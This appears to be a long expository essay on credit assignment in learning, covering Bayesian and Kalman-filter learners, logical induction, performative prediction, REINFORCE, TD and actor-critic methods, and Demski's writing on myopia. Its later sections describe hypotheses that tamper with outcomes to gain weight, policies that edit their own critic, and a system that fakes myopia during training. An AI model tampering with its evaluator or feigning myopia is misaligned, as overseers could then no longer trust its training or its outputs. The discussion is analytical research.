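So far each hypothesis has gained or lost weight as a whole, but many predictions are sums of parts, so a learner also needs to know which part to correct. Psychologists study this with experiments in which an animal sees a light and hears a tone, and then receives food. In the classic model by Rescorla and Wagner, each cue has a weight, the expected reward is the sum of the weights of the cues present, and the prediction error δ is the actual reward minus the expected one. The weight of every cue present changes by αδ, where α is a fixed learning rate. Two equally intense cues thus receive equal credit, even if the animal has met one a thousand times and is meeting the other for the first time.

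Gershman (2015), in *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, compares this with the Kalman filter, which applies Bayes' rule to the same problem. Here a hypothesis is a complete set of weights, one for each cue, and the learner spreads its belief over all such sets. If the prior and the noise in the rewards both follow bell curves, the learner needs to store only a best estimate for each weight, a variance that measures its uncertainty, and a covariance for each pair of cues. With uncorrelated estimates, the share of the error that goes to a cue is

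(the cue's variance) / (the sum of the variances of all cues present + the noise variance)

Suppose the variance is 1 for the light's weight, 0.25 for the tone's weight and 0.25 for the noise, so the denominator is 1.5. After a prediction error of 1, the light's weight rises by 1/1.5 = 0.67 and the tone's by 0.25/1.5 = 0.17. The remaining 0.17 of the error is attributed to noise. The light gets more of the credit than the tone because its old weight was less certain, having been estimated from less evidence.

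The Kalman filter explains a result that the Rescorla–Wagner model can't. Animals that have repeatedly encountered a cue without a reward are later slower to learn that the cue predicts one. During the first phase, they neither expect nor receive a reward, so there is no prediction error and, according to the Rescorla–Wagner model, no learning. In the Kalman filter, each exposure makes the animal more certain that the cue's weight is near zero, so later errors change the weight less.

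The covariances let the learner assign credit to absent cues. If the light and the tone both started with a weight of zero, they now have weights of 0.67 and 0.17. The learner has good evidence about their sum but less about how it divides, so if one weight is higher than estimated, the other is probably lower. The covariance of −0.17 represents this relationship. If the light then appears alone and the same reward of 1 follows, the error is 0.33. The light's weight rises to 0.86, and the absent tone's weight falls from 0.17 to 0.07.

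Psychologists call this backward blocking, and have observed it in people. *Forward and backward blocking in statistical learning* (Nazlı, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) tested for it in an online task without rewards. Participants saw one or two objects followed by another, and pressed a key to classify the last object as electronic or not. They were not told that there was anything to learn, but they could respond faster if they had learned which objects went together. In the backward version, objects A and B first appeared together before X, and then A appeared alone before X. The second phase weakened the association between B and X, as the Kalman filter predicts.

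But the same study found no forward blocking, where people learn that A leads to X before they see A and B together. Since A already predicts X, little error should remain to drive learning about B. Participants instead showed a larger response advantage for B than for a control object. The Kalman filter predicts forward blocking just as the older model does, so the results only partly support it. Nazlı and colleagues also note that backward blocking can occur without Bayes' rule in a modified Rescorla–Wagner model, where learning about an absent cue can change if a cue it usually appears with brings it to mind.

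### Logical induction: traders that bet on only some questions

The Kalman filter can divide credit neatly because its hypotheses all have the same simple form. In general, a Bayesian hypothesis has to assign a probability to everything the learner might observe. So someone who knows only one reliable pattern can't contribute it without also inventing forecasts for everything else.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a market with smaller participants. The market is designed to handle uncertainty about mathematics, which standard probability theory rules out. The theory requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of a statement as of the axioms it follows from, so someone certain of the axioms of arithmetic would have to be certain of every theorem, including those nobody has proved. But a reasoner with limited time may reasonably give a 10 per cent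 probability to the claim that some distant digit of π is a 7.

In the market, every mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true, and the reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price of its share. A separate deductive process, such as a program that searches for proofs, slowly publishes theorems. Traders are programs that look at the prices each day and choose which shares to buy and sell. A trader need not trade in every sentence. It can also profit without interpreting a sentence, for example by comparing the sentence's price with the price of its double negation, then buying the cheaper share and selling the more expensive one.

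A trader can profit even from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose it buys ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents and ten of another at 30 cents, for $5 in total. The process then proves that at least one of the two is true. The shares are now worth at least $10, even if no proof ever settles which sentence is true.

The logical induction criterion is a condition on the whole sequence of prices. On any day, a trader's holdings have a value in each world consistent with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded over all days and all these worlds, but its possible gains are not. A market satisfies the criterion if no efficient trader exploits it, where "efficient" means that the time needed to choose the trades for day n is at most polynomial in n. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader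 could buy one share a day. Once the proof appeared, the trader would gain 50 cents on each day's share, so the price can't stay at 50 cents if the market satisfies the criterion.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can produce such prices. They list the efficient traders, admit more of them each day, give each a limited budget and combine their orders into those of one large trader. The program then searches for prices at which the combined trades of day n can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. These gains total less than $1, so the large trader can't exploit the market, and by construction no small trader can either. A trader that has used up its budget can no longer trade, while one that has made profits can lose more.

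The search works only if traders respond smoothly to prices. For example, a sentence might mean "my price today is below 50 cents". A trader that bought it below 50 cents and sold it at or above 50 cents would always be right, so it would trade at every price. If its orders have to change gradually as the price changes, it stops trading at some price near 50 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their construction extends the market of Beygelzimer and colleagues, and the proofs for both use a bound on bettors' gains. In the Kelly market, regret is bounded because no bettor can own more than all the money. Logical induction defines good reasoning by a bound on profits, and many other properties follow from that definition. The prices become logically consistent in the limit. They also come to reflect any pattern among theorems that an efficient program can recognise, often long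 before the theorems are proved. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows.

The traders resemble the small rules of the Michigan approach to classifier systems more than the complete rule sets of the Pittsburgh approach. Unlike Holland's parasites, though, a trader can't survive on payments that another makes by mistake, because the traders deal with a central market.

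New traders are also more like new scientific theories than Bayesian hypotheses are. A Bayesian has every hypothesis from the start and updates fully on each observation at once. But astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein had a theory to explain it, and then counted the old data in the theory's favour. Garrabrant and colleagues claim only weak progress on this problem, because their algorithm finds new theories by going through all efficient programs one by one.

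The algorithm is far too slow to use. Its guarantees concern the long run, and there is no computable limit on how long that is. It also has no way to focus on the questions that matter for a decision, although researchers have since built decision theories on it.

### Hypotheses that influence what they predict

All of these rules score forecasts against outcomes, regardless of whether the forecaster helped cause the outcome. Demski has described what can happen to a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses can influence outcomes. Suppose the hypotheses are programs, and each can write messages to the engineers in a diagnostic log. A program could print stock tips, and people might act on them. People are more likely to read messages from hypotheses with a high probability.

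Bayes' rule does not favour a message just because it makes the world easier to predict. If a message raises every hypothesis's forecast of what happens from 0.95 to 0.99, their relative weights don't change, so the hypothesis that produced the message (its author) gains no weight. The author gains much more from a message that leads to an event only it had forecast. Suppose the author's tampering lowers its own forecast of the actual outcome from 0.95 to 0.9, and lowers its rivals' forecasts from 0.95 to 0.5. Every forecast is now worse, but the author's weight relative to each rival grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 in every round. If it starts as one of 100 equally likely hypotheses, its probability is 78 per cent after ten rounds. The system's forecast drops from 0.95 to just over 0.5 when the tampering begins, then recovers as the author gains weight, but never to more than 0.9.

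The regret bound holds throughout, with the system's total loss staying within 4.6 of the author's, because the theorem compares forecasts only on the events that occurred, not on those that would have occurred without the tampering. Full feedback also leaves out those counterfactual events, since it gives every hypothesis's score only on the actual sequence.

Demski compares the effect to natural selection, which can spread a gene that poisons the air for the whole species if it harms its carriers slightly less than it harms the others. Suchow, Bourgin and Griffiths explain in *Evolution in Mind* that a standard model of selection has the same form as Bayes' rule. The model multiplies each variant's share of the population by its fitness and divides by the average fitness, so fitness corresponds to the likelihood. In both cases, a variant or hypothesis can gain by lowering the average.

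Readers of Demski's argument objected that hypotheses don't want anything. In probability theory a hypothesis is just a set of possible worlds, so it can't print messages or plan to harm its rivals. Demski replied that in a system with a rich set of hypotheses, each one may be a piece of code that does things when it runs. "Wanting" is shorthand for a selection effect in which programs that happen to tamper in this way gain weight, so the most influential programs are more likely to be ones that tamper. For example, a program that writes random text to the log and can reproduce it will gain weight if the system later has to predict the log's contents, even though the program has no goal or plan.

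Another objection was that the log is a design flaw. Removing it would help, but Demski pointed out that forecasts can serve the same purpose if people use them to make decisions. Demski also agreed that the problem doesn't arise with fixed training data that the hypotheses can't affect, so it applies mainly to online learning. The argument is still a thought experiment, and it requires some hypothesis in the set to have the right kind of influence.

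### Scoring forecasts that change the outcome

Research on performative prediction, which studies forecasts that affect what they predict, usually considers a single expert who chooses what to report. A scoring rule is proper if experts can expect the best score by reporting what they believe, and the log score is one example. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces the usual assumption behind such rules, that the forecaster can't influence the event, to a 1956 paper by McCarthy.

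A bank run shows what goes wrong without that assumption. Suppose an expert publicly forecasts a bank's collapse with probability p, and frightened depositors then make the true probability 0.1 + 0.8p. Only a forecast of 50 per cent is still accurate once published, and its expected log score is −0.69. A forecast of 10 per cent makes the true probability 18 per cent, so it is wrong, but its expected score is higher, at −0.50. The expert scores better by understating the risk because the lower forecast makes the outcome less uncertain.

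Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast a fixed point if it matches the expert's beliefs after it is made public. They prove that the report with the best expected score is generally not a fixed point. For events with two possible outcomes, some scoring rules can bring the best report as close to a fixed point as desired, provided the forecast's influence is bounded, but no scoring rule can do this for events with more than two outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, reaches a similar negative result for standard proper rules, and also constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate two-outcome events in a model that includes audits.

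These remedies don't carry over directly to Demski's case, because a rule that rewards one expert for honest reports doesn't stop a hypothesis from gaining credit when its rivals predict worse. An expert who wants a high score benefits from making the world more predictable, but a competing hypothesis benefits from making it harder for its rivals to predict.

Oesterheld and colleagues also consider an expert who ignores the forecast's influence and treats the probability of collapse as given. This expert settles on a report only if it is the best one for the situation the report creates. This does lead to fixed points. The bank example has only one, at 50 per cent. If depositors reacted more sharply, there could be one fixed point at which nearly everyone expects the bank to survive and another at which nearly everyone expects it to fail. Both forecasts would be accurate, so an expert who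 cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer the one that saves the bank.

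## Policy gradients and learned critics

Bayes' rule relies on full feedback, but an agent that acts usually sees only the reward of the action it took. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) showed that such an agent can still improve on average. Its algorithm, REINFORCE, is the simplest of the policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward.

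### Deriving REINFORCE

Suppose the agent makes a single choice. It picks action a with probability π(a), which depends on adjustable parameters θ, and the action earns r(a) on average. The expected reward is

J = Σ π(a) r(a)

The gradient ∇J is the direction in θ that raises J fastest. Three lines turn it into something the agent can estimate:

1. ∇J = Σ r(a) ∇π(a)
2. ∇J = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇ln π(a)
3. ∇J = the average of r ∇ln π(a) over the actions the agent chooses

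Line 1 holds r(a) fixed while the policy changes, so an action's reward must not depend on how likely the agent was to choose it. Line 2 uses the identity ∇π = π ∇ln π, which requires a smooth policy that gives every action some probability. Line 3 replaces a sum over all actions with samples, which works only if the agent draws its actions from the policy it is adjusting.

In an episode with many steps, the probability of the sequence is the product of the probabilities of the agent's choices and the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't contain θ. The agent can therefore apply the rule without knowing how its environment works, although researchers dispute whether this means it needs no model. For each parameter, the agent keeps a running total of ∇ln π and multiplies it by the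 return when the episode ends.

### Two actions and a baseline

A common choice is the softmax policy, which gives each action a number called a logit and makes π(a) proportional to exp(θₐ). After choosing a and receiving r, REINFORCE adds r(1 − π(a)) to the logit of a and subtracts rπ(b) from the logit of every other action b. (A learning rate scales both changes, and is 1 in this example.)

Suppose the first action gives a reward of 11, the second gives 10, and the agent chooses each with probability 1/2. A baseline is a number that the agent subtracts from every reward before updating.

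| Action chosen | Reward | Change in the first logit | Change with a baseline of 10.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 | +5.5 | +0.25 |
| Second | 10 | −5 | +0.25 |
| Average | | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The true gradient is π₁π₂(11 − 10) = 0.25, so the average is right in both columns. Without a baseline, the agent makes whatever it just did more likely. It still improves, without needing to know whether 10 is a good reward, because the probabilities have to sum to one. Each action gains at the other's expense, and the one with the higher reward gains slightly more.

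Without a baseline, the updates are noisy. Each differs from the average by 5.25, which is 21 times the average itself. The agent needs 21² = 441 tries before the standard error of the mean update falls to 0.25, and even then the mean has the wrong sign about one time in six. Adding 1,000 to both rewards would leave the average at 0.25 but change the individual updates to +505.5 and −505.

Subtracting a baseline b doesn't change the average update as long as b doesn't depend on the action chosen. The action probabilities always sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero, and multiplying that sum by b still gives zero. A simple baseline is a running average of past rewards. Williams cites a 1984 comparison by Richard Sutton in which REINFORCE with such a baseline beat every other algorithm tested. A baseline gives the agent a standard for good and bad rewards, but this standard is a prediction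 the agent has to learn. The prediction can also go out of date, as it did for Gemp and colleagues' bidding agents when the agents' profit margins shrank.

### Settling on the worse action

Noise can also change where learning ends. An older rule that Williams discusses adjusts the probabilities directly instead of the logits. It always settles on a single action, which may be the worse one. Suppose each reward for the worse action halves the probability of the better one. An agent that starts with equal probabilities then has a 29 per cent chance of choosing the worse action every time.

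Softmax policies avoid this trap. *Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) proved that REINFORCE without a baseline converges to the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate. As an action's probability approaches 1, the factor 1 − π(a) shrinks its updates, so the total probability of the alternatives falls no faster than about 1/t after t tries. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, the agent never stops trying alternatives. The proof covers single choices with bounded rewards and assumes that no two actions have the same average reward.

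Convergence can still take too long to be useful. In simulations with four actions and ten runs per learning rate, every run at rates of 1 and 10 quickly found the best action. After a million steps, one run at a rate of 100 and three runs at a rate of 1,000 were still far from it.

*A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) gives a finite-time guarantee that regret grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of time if the learning rate is small compared with the square of the gap between the best and second-best actions. The agent doesn't know this gap in advance. Lattimore's earlier paper on a continuous-time version of the problem, *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), shows that regret can grow linearly with time when the learning rate is only a constant factor above the squared gap. For the same continuous-time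 model, *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jia and Ouyang, 2026) proves logarithmic regret under a limit on the learning rate that scales with the gap rather than its square, but also falls as the number of actions grows.

The choice of baseline can also affect which action the agent settles on. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied the natural policy gradient, a variant that makes larger updates after unlikely actions. When two actions paid 1 and 0 and the baseline was −1, both rewards were above the baseline, so taking either action made the agent more likely to repeat it. Between 5 and 22 per cent of runs ended on the worse action, depending on the step size. A low baseline leads an agent to repeat its early actions, while a high one leads it to try others. In one problem with three actions, the baseline that gave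 the least noisy updates could lead to a worse action, while another with noisier updates always led to the best one. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that using the policy's current value as the baseline can ensure that the natural policy gradient finds the best policy.

### Learning from later predictions

In tasks with many steps, basic REINFORCE multiplies every action's update by the same return. Williams found it especially slow on such tasks, since it spreads credit or blame evenly over all past steps. One improvement is to leave out of each action's update the rewards that came before it, because the action can't have caused them. Most other improvements depend on predicting the return.

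Temporal-difference (TD) learning keeps an estimate V(s) of the value of each state. After each step from s to s′ with reward r, it calculates the TD error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and adds αδ to V(s), where α is a learning rate. A chess program that expected to win 60 per cent of the time, and after the next move expects 30 per cent, can learn from the drop before the game ends. Barto describes this as an unusual kind of supervised learning, because the target includes the learner's own later prediction. Arthur Samuel's checkers program used a similar idea in 1959.

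Q-learning applies the idea to action values. It moves Q(s, a) towards r plus γ times the highest action value in the next state. Because this target doesn't depend on which action the agent takes next, Q-learning can learn about the best policy while the agent follows a more exploratory one.

An actor-critic method keeps the policy and the value estimate separate. The critic learns V by TD learning. The actor changes its parameters by δ ∇ln π(a), using the TD error δ where REINFORCE would use the return. The critic uses δ to correct its prediction, and the actor uses it as a measure of whether things went better or worse than expected. If the critic is exact, δ averages to the action's advantage. Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson tested this arrangement in 1983 on balancing a pole, where the only feedback was a penalty when the pole fell.

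Neuroscientists have found a similar signal in the brain. Neurons that release dopamine respond strongly to rewards an animal doesn't expect, and as the animal learns, the response moves to the earliest cue that predicts the reward. Barto considers it plausible that the brain, like an actor-critic method, uses this signal both to correct predictions and to select actions.

### A chain with three steps

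Suppose an agent at Start goes left or right with equal probability. If it goes right, it passes through A and B and then receives a reward of 2 or 0 with equal probability. If it goes left, it receives nothing. There is no discounting, and later actions make no difference. The true values are 0.5 for Start and 1 for both A and B, so going right has an advantage of +0.5.

The critic's values all start at zero, and α = 0.1. On the first run that ends with a reward of 2, the three TD errors are 0, 0 and 2, so only V(B) changes, to 0.2. The reward affects V(A) on a later run and V(Start) on one after that, much as strength moved back one link per round in Holland's chains.

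Eligibility traces speed this up. Each state the agent visits gets a trace of 1, which is multiplied by γλ at every later step, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. Each TD error changes the values of all recent states in proportion to their traces. With λ = 0.9, the first reward of 2 raises the value of B by 0.2, A by 0.18 and Start by 0.162.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, use the same weights to estimate advantages for the actor:

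Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, the estimate is the next TD error alone. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the actual return minus V(s).

Suppose the critic is half trained, with values of 0.5 for Start, 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B. After the agent goes right, the TD errors are 0, 0.3, and then 1.2 or −0.8. The estimated advantage of going right, which is really 0.5, is:

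| λ | If the reward is 2 | If the reward is 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 1.24 | −0.38 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

At λ = 0 there is no noise, but the agent gives the right action no credit, because the critic hasn't learned that A is better than Start. At λ = 1 the credit is correct on average, but in half of all runs the right action looks bad. This is a trade-off between bias (error in the average) and variance (noise around it). More samples reduce the variance but not the bias. Schulman and colleagues warn that a biased method can settle on a policy that small changes would improve.

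The trade-off disappears if the critic is exact, because its estimate then reflects a delayed consequence right after the action that caused it. The first TD error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on every run, so λ = 0 gives the right answer without noise.

The settings γ and λ cause different kinds of bias. A λ below 1 causes bias only where the critic is wrong. But if the aim is to maximize total undiscounted reward, a γ below 1 causes bias even with an exact critic, because it gives late rewards less weight in the quantity the critic predicts. In tests on a simulated two-legged robot, Schulman and colleagues got the best results with γ between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99. They found that λ = 0 caused too much bias to work well. The robot ran with a fast, stable gait after the equivalent of 5.8 days of practice.

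### When these methods converge

For a fixed policy and a finite table of states, the ideal TD update averages over all possible next steps. Pignatelli and colleagues note that each update of the whole table multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, 69 updates are enough to halve the error, but with γ = 0.999 it can take 693. TD learning uses samples instead of exact averages, so to converge it must also keep visiting every state and reduce its learning rate at a suitable pace.

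Q-learning needs similar conditions. Hamza and Chen (2026) report in *Achieving ε⁻² Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions* that Q-learning can get within ε of the best values using a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about four times as many samples. The exploratory policy must be able to reach any state from any other.

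Actor-critic methods are harder to analyze because the critic estimates the value of a policy that keeps changing. *A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2026) traces the first convergence proof to Konda and Borkar in 1999. A 2022 analysis put the number of samples needed at about 1/ε^2.5, but only to reach a policy where the gradient is nearly zero, which may not be the best policy. Many proofs also assumed that every policy the agent passes through explores well. Hamza and Chen point out that this is circular, because the algorithm under study produces those policies.

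Hamza and Chen prove that an actor and critic that learn at the same time can get within ε of the best policy at the 1/ε² rate. They assume only that some policy can get from any state to any other. The agent collects its data with a separate policy that tries every action, and the critic corrects for the difference between that policy and the one being learned.

The result applies to tables with one entry for each state and action. In a neural network, correcting the value of one state changes the values of others. If the data also come from a different policy, TD updates can then make the estimates grow without limit.

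### What delay and rare rewards cost

The 1/ε² rate describes how learning time grows with the accuracy required, but not how it grows with the delay before a reward. Suppose an agent's first action raises or lowers the final reward by 0.5, and each of the k steps in between adds a random +1 or −1 that doesn't depend on that action. Even with a perfect baseline, REINFORCE's updates to the first action's logit average 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.5√k. The agent needs 4k episodes to bring the standard error down to 0.25, which is 40 episodes for a delay of 10 steps and 4,000 for a delay of 1,000.

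A critic removes this noise if its value estimates correctly average the irrelevant rewards to zero, since the first TD error then already contains the effect of the first action. But the critic has to learn the values of the states in between from data that are just as noisy. It helps most when many episodes pass through the same states, so that what it learns from one episode applies to others.

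Rare rewards cause a different problem. If an agent has to make n two-way choices correctly before it receives any reward, random behaviour succeeds once in 2ⁿ episodes, or about once in a thousand for n = 10 and once in a million for n = 20. Until the first success, every return is zero and a critic initialised at zero has no TD error, so neither the actor nor the critic learns. Hamza and Chen's condition can hold in such a task, because some policy reaches the reward, but convergence would still take an impractical number of episodes.

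The discount also limits how far back credit can reach. With γ = 0.995, rewards more than about 200 steps away count for little. With λ = 0.96 as well, TD errors more than about 22 steps after the action add little to the estimate. The robot's episodes lasted up to 2,000 steps, and at this discount a reward at the end would have had a weight of about 0.00004 at the start. This did little harm because the robot earned reward for forward speed at every step. The experiment therefore shows that the robot could learn in long episodes, but it doesn't show learning from long-delayed rewards.

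TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program from the early 1990s, had a harder problem because it had to learn from the results of whole games. It used TD learning with a neural network and played almost as well as the world's best players. It needed more than a million games against itself, which is possible only where a simulator can generate experience quickly.

### The critic as a predictor

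The critic predicts the return and learns from the difference between its prediction and a target. It therefore has a known error to correct, while the actor, which chooses the actions, only receives an evaluation of them. Schulman and colleagues train their critic by ordinary regression on observed returns. To keep it from overfitting the latest batch, they treat each prediction as the centre of a bell curve and limit how far the curves can move in one update.

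Some actor-critic methods update the actor before the critic. The actor learns from the critic's prediction errors, so if the critic went first and fitted the new data perfectly, every TD error would be zero and the actor would learn nothing.

A Bayesian critic would lower its learning rate as it gathered observations. At B, the return is 2 or 0 and the true value is 1. TD learning with a fixed α of 0.1 moves the estimate a tenth of the way to each new return, so the estimate keeps varying around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.23. A Bayesian critic that starts with a vague prior and assumes normally distributed noise gives the nth observation a weight of about 1/n. The standard deviation of its estimate is 0.1 after 100 visits and keeps falling with more visits. The Kalman filter in Gershman's work had the same advantage over the Rescorla–Wagner model, which, like the simple critic, has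 a fixed learning rate.

A fixed learning rate can be useful when the policy is changing, because old returns describe a policy the agent no longer follows. A Bayesian who assumed a constant value would give old returns too much weight, and allowing for change would require a model of how the policy changes.

TD learning also treats its own estimate of the next state's value as if it were an observation. When it updates Start, it uses V(A) in the same way whether the agent has visited A once or a thousand times. A Bayesian agent would take its uncertainty about A into account. If it knew that A led to B, it would also raise its estimate of A as soon as it learned that B was worth more than expected. Without traces, the TD critic changes its estimate of A only when the agent next passes through A. But the critic stores just one number for each state and needs no prior over possible environments.

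## Whether learning to act requires learning to predict

In an actor-critic method, the critic learns from a known error and the actor learns from the critic. In *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019), Demski argued that any agent that learns to act needs something like this critic, but called the argument intuitive and conjectural. Demski later conceded a plausible counterexample, and older results on bandit problems weaken the argument further.

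### The gradient gap

The argument has five steps:

1. To learn, a system needs a direction in which to change that is more likely than not an improvement. Demski calls this direction a gradient or an update, whether or not it involves any calculus.
2. Feedback on a prediction supplies the direction, because it shows which forecasts would have scored better.
3. Feedback on actions doesn't supply it, because the agent doesn't know which of its actions earned the reward.
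4. Even an agent that knew this would have only bandit feedback, so it couldn't tell whether the alternatives would have paid more or less.
5. The agent must therefore take its direction from a source that already has one. It learns to predict reward, and uses the predictions to judge its actions.

Demski calls this difference between prediction and action the gradient gap. Companies close it with a model of their own business. Managers can't tell from a poor profit figure whom to fire, but with the model they can separate weak sales from high production costs and disregard a loss that a recession caused.

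Demski uses the word "model" very broadly. A critic counts as one, although it predicts only the expected return and researchers call the method model-free. The assumption that experience divides into episodes also counts, because it links each reward only to actions in the same episode. Using the word this broadly makes the argument harder to refute but weakens its conclusion. A programmer who divides a task into episodes has made an assumption about the environment, but the agent hasn't learned to predict anything.

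### Keeping goals away from beliefs

Demski accepts that agents with two levels of learning work, but finds them unsatisfying because they need separate update rules for beliefs and actions, and the beliefs need protection from the actions. Suppose a policy earns credit whenever the critic's estimate rises. If the policy could also edit the critic, it could earn credit by raising the estimate for whatever happens next. Designers prevent this by letting the critic learn only from its prediction errors.

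This protection has a drawback, because an agent needs its goals to determine which predictions matter. An animal in a forest should put its effort into predicting bears and berries, not the movement of every leaf. But if goals are allowed to influence beliefs for this purpose, they may also distort them, a danger Demski compares to the parasites in Holland's system. The problem is also circular, because an agent needs sophisticated computation to judge which computations are worth running, and it has to learn that computation too.

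Demski also objected that an agent that maximizes utility with its actions and accuracy with its beliefs is "two different consequentialist agents". A reader replied that a predictor only follows a rule that happens to make it accurate, without planning how to become accurate. Demski agreed and called the original description overdramatic. The remaining concern is that an agent capable of planning would depend on a part of itself that can't plan and that it must not freely alter. In classical decision theory, the complete class theorem gives a more unified account by deriving probabilities from an agent's willingness to accept clear improvements.

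Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, didn't see a problem with the two levels. Byrnes wanted accurate beliefs and compared them to a pocket calculator, a tool that doesn't need to share its user's goals. For Byrnes, the practical task was to let goals guide beliefs in useful ways while making it hard for goals to corrupt them outright. Demski largely agreed, adding that it helps if the predictor has information about what the planner is doing. A logical inductor, for example, would learn to discount a planner's attempts to mislead it, as long as the planner couldn't tamper with its hardware or inputs. Byrnes also mentioned active inference, a theory that perception and movement are both driven by a single process of reducing prediction error, but Demski suspected that it hides the problem more than it solves it.

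The exchange makes the two-level design look less like a paradox than an engineering problem. It doesn't address whether the design is necessary.

### Myopia and partial agency

Demski's interest in the gap came from a broader question about which consequences a learner optimizes. A myopic learner optimizes only some of the consequences of its outputs. To make this more precise, Demski gives each decision a list of weights, one for every reward the agent will ever receive. A learner is myopic if the relative weights differ between decisions. For example, a learner that considers only that day's reward in each decision is myopic, because Tuesday's reward has no weight in Monday's decision but full weight in Tuesday's. Exponential discounting is not myopic in this sense, because the weight of Friday's reward relative to Saturday's is the same in both decisions. Demski later said that no definition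 so far, including this one, captured everything the word was meant to cover.

Partial agency is the more general idea of optimizing through some channels of influence and ignoring others. *Partial Agency*, an essay Demski published earlier in 2019, illustrates it with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver known never to swerve would win most games. But a learner that receives credit for one game at a time takes the other driver's expectations as given, so it has no incentive to build that reputation. Partial agency is desirable in prediction. A weather forecaster could in principle reduce errors by changing the forecast or the weather, and people want only the forecast to be changed.

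Demski argues that learning tends to produce partial agency by default. Suppose one program in a Bayesian mixture accepts an extra log loss of 0.1 on one question to make the next question easier, which reduces every program's loss by 1. The tampering program's total loss falls by 0.9 for each pair of questions, but the other programs' losses fall by 1, so its weight relative to each of them drops by about 10 per cent per pair. After 50 pairs, less than 1 per cent of its relative weight remains. In Demski's other example of tampering, the program gained weight because it increased the other programs' losses more than its own. Bayes' rule therefore removes tampering that helps every program equally, but not tampering that gives the tampering program an advantage over the others.

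Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher whose work on myopia prompted the essay, pointed out that a training process can favour myopic behaviour without producing a myopic system. A system with long-term goals might fake myopia during training, and it might be simpler than a truly myopic one, so training could find it first. Demski agreed that the argument applies to what survives in the long run, not to what training finds first.

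### Why myopia differs from independent episodes

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, proposed a simpler explanation of partial agency. Learning algorithms usually treat their data points as independent samples, so they can't credit an answer for its effect on later questions. Demski at first accepted this explanation but later decided that the independence assumption wasn't the cause. Solomonoff induction, which applies Bayes' rule to all computable hypotheses, doesn't assume independence and can use the entire past. But it still scores each forecast only on the next observation, so the tampering program above would lose weight under Solomonoff induction too.

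A learner is myopic if it optimizes each episode separately, whether or not the episodes are independent in its environment. For example, a delivery robot might receive credit for each day's deliveries separately. If engineers recharge it every night, the days are independent and the robot loses nothing by ignoring the next day. If it has to recharge itself, each day affects the next, but this training doesn't reward it for ending the day with a full battery.

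Demski combined these ideas in a conjecture that no learning scheme rewards full agency, meaning optimization through every available channel. The conjecture would follow if learning to act always requires a model and models always lead to some form of myopia. Demski didn't give it a high probability, and noted as a reason for doubt that an agent able to modify itself often benefits from making its decisions more consistent. The conjecture also lacks a precise statement, and full agency may not be well defined, since total reward without discounting can be infinite.

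### Searching for policies without a model

If learning to act requires a model, there should be no good method that does without one. Demski looked for a model-free counterpart to AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable model of its environment. In *Optimal Direct Policy Search*, Glasmachers and Schmidhuber assume instead that the best policy is a computer program, and search through all programs for it. Each round of their algorithm has three steps:

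1. It takes the first N programs on a list of all programs and runs each for E episodes, with a limit of C computing steps.
2. It picks the program with the highest average score.
3. It uses that program for X further episodes.

All four numbers grow without limit from round to round. E must grow faster than N, because the risk that a poor program looks best by luck is at most proportional to N/E. X must grow faster than N × E, so that testing takes a shrinking share of the agent's time. Glasmachers and Schmidhuber prove that the agent's average score then converges to the best that any computable policy can achieve.

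They tested the method on a task with 49 states in which the agent observed only one bit at each step and its actions had the opposite effect 30 per cent of the time. They replaced general programs with tables that listed an action for each recent sequence of bits. The best policy was the 128th on the list and became available in round 13, but the algorithm identified it reliably only from about round 20, when it was averaging over enough episodes.

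The proof requires episode length to have a bounded mean and variance under every policy. Glasmachers and Schmidhuber say this corresponds to the usual assumption of ergodicity, which means roughly that the environment keeps returning to the same states, so no mistake is permanent. In the published algorithm, the number of episodes for each policy grows along with the computing time, but the algorithm does not lengthen the episodes, although Demski describes the method as dividing experience into longer and longer episodes.

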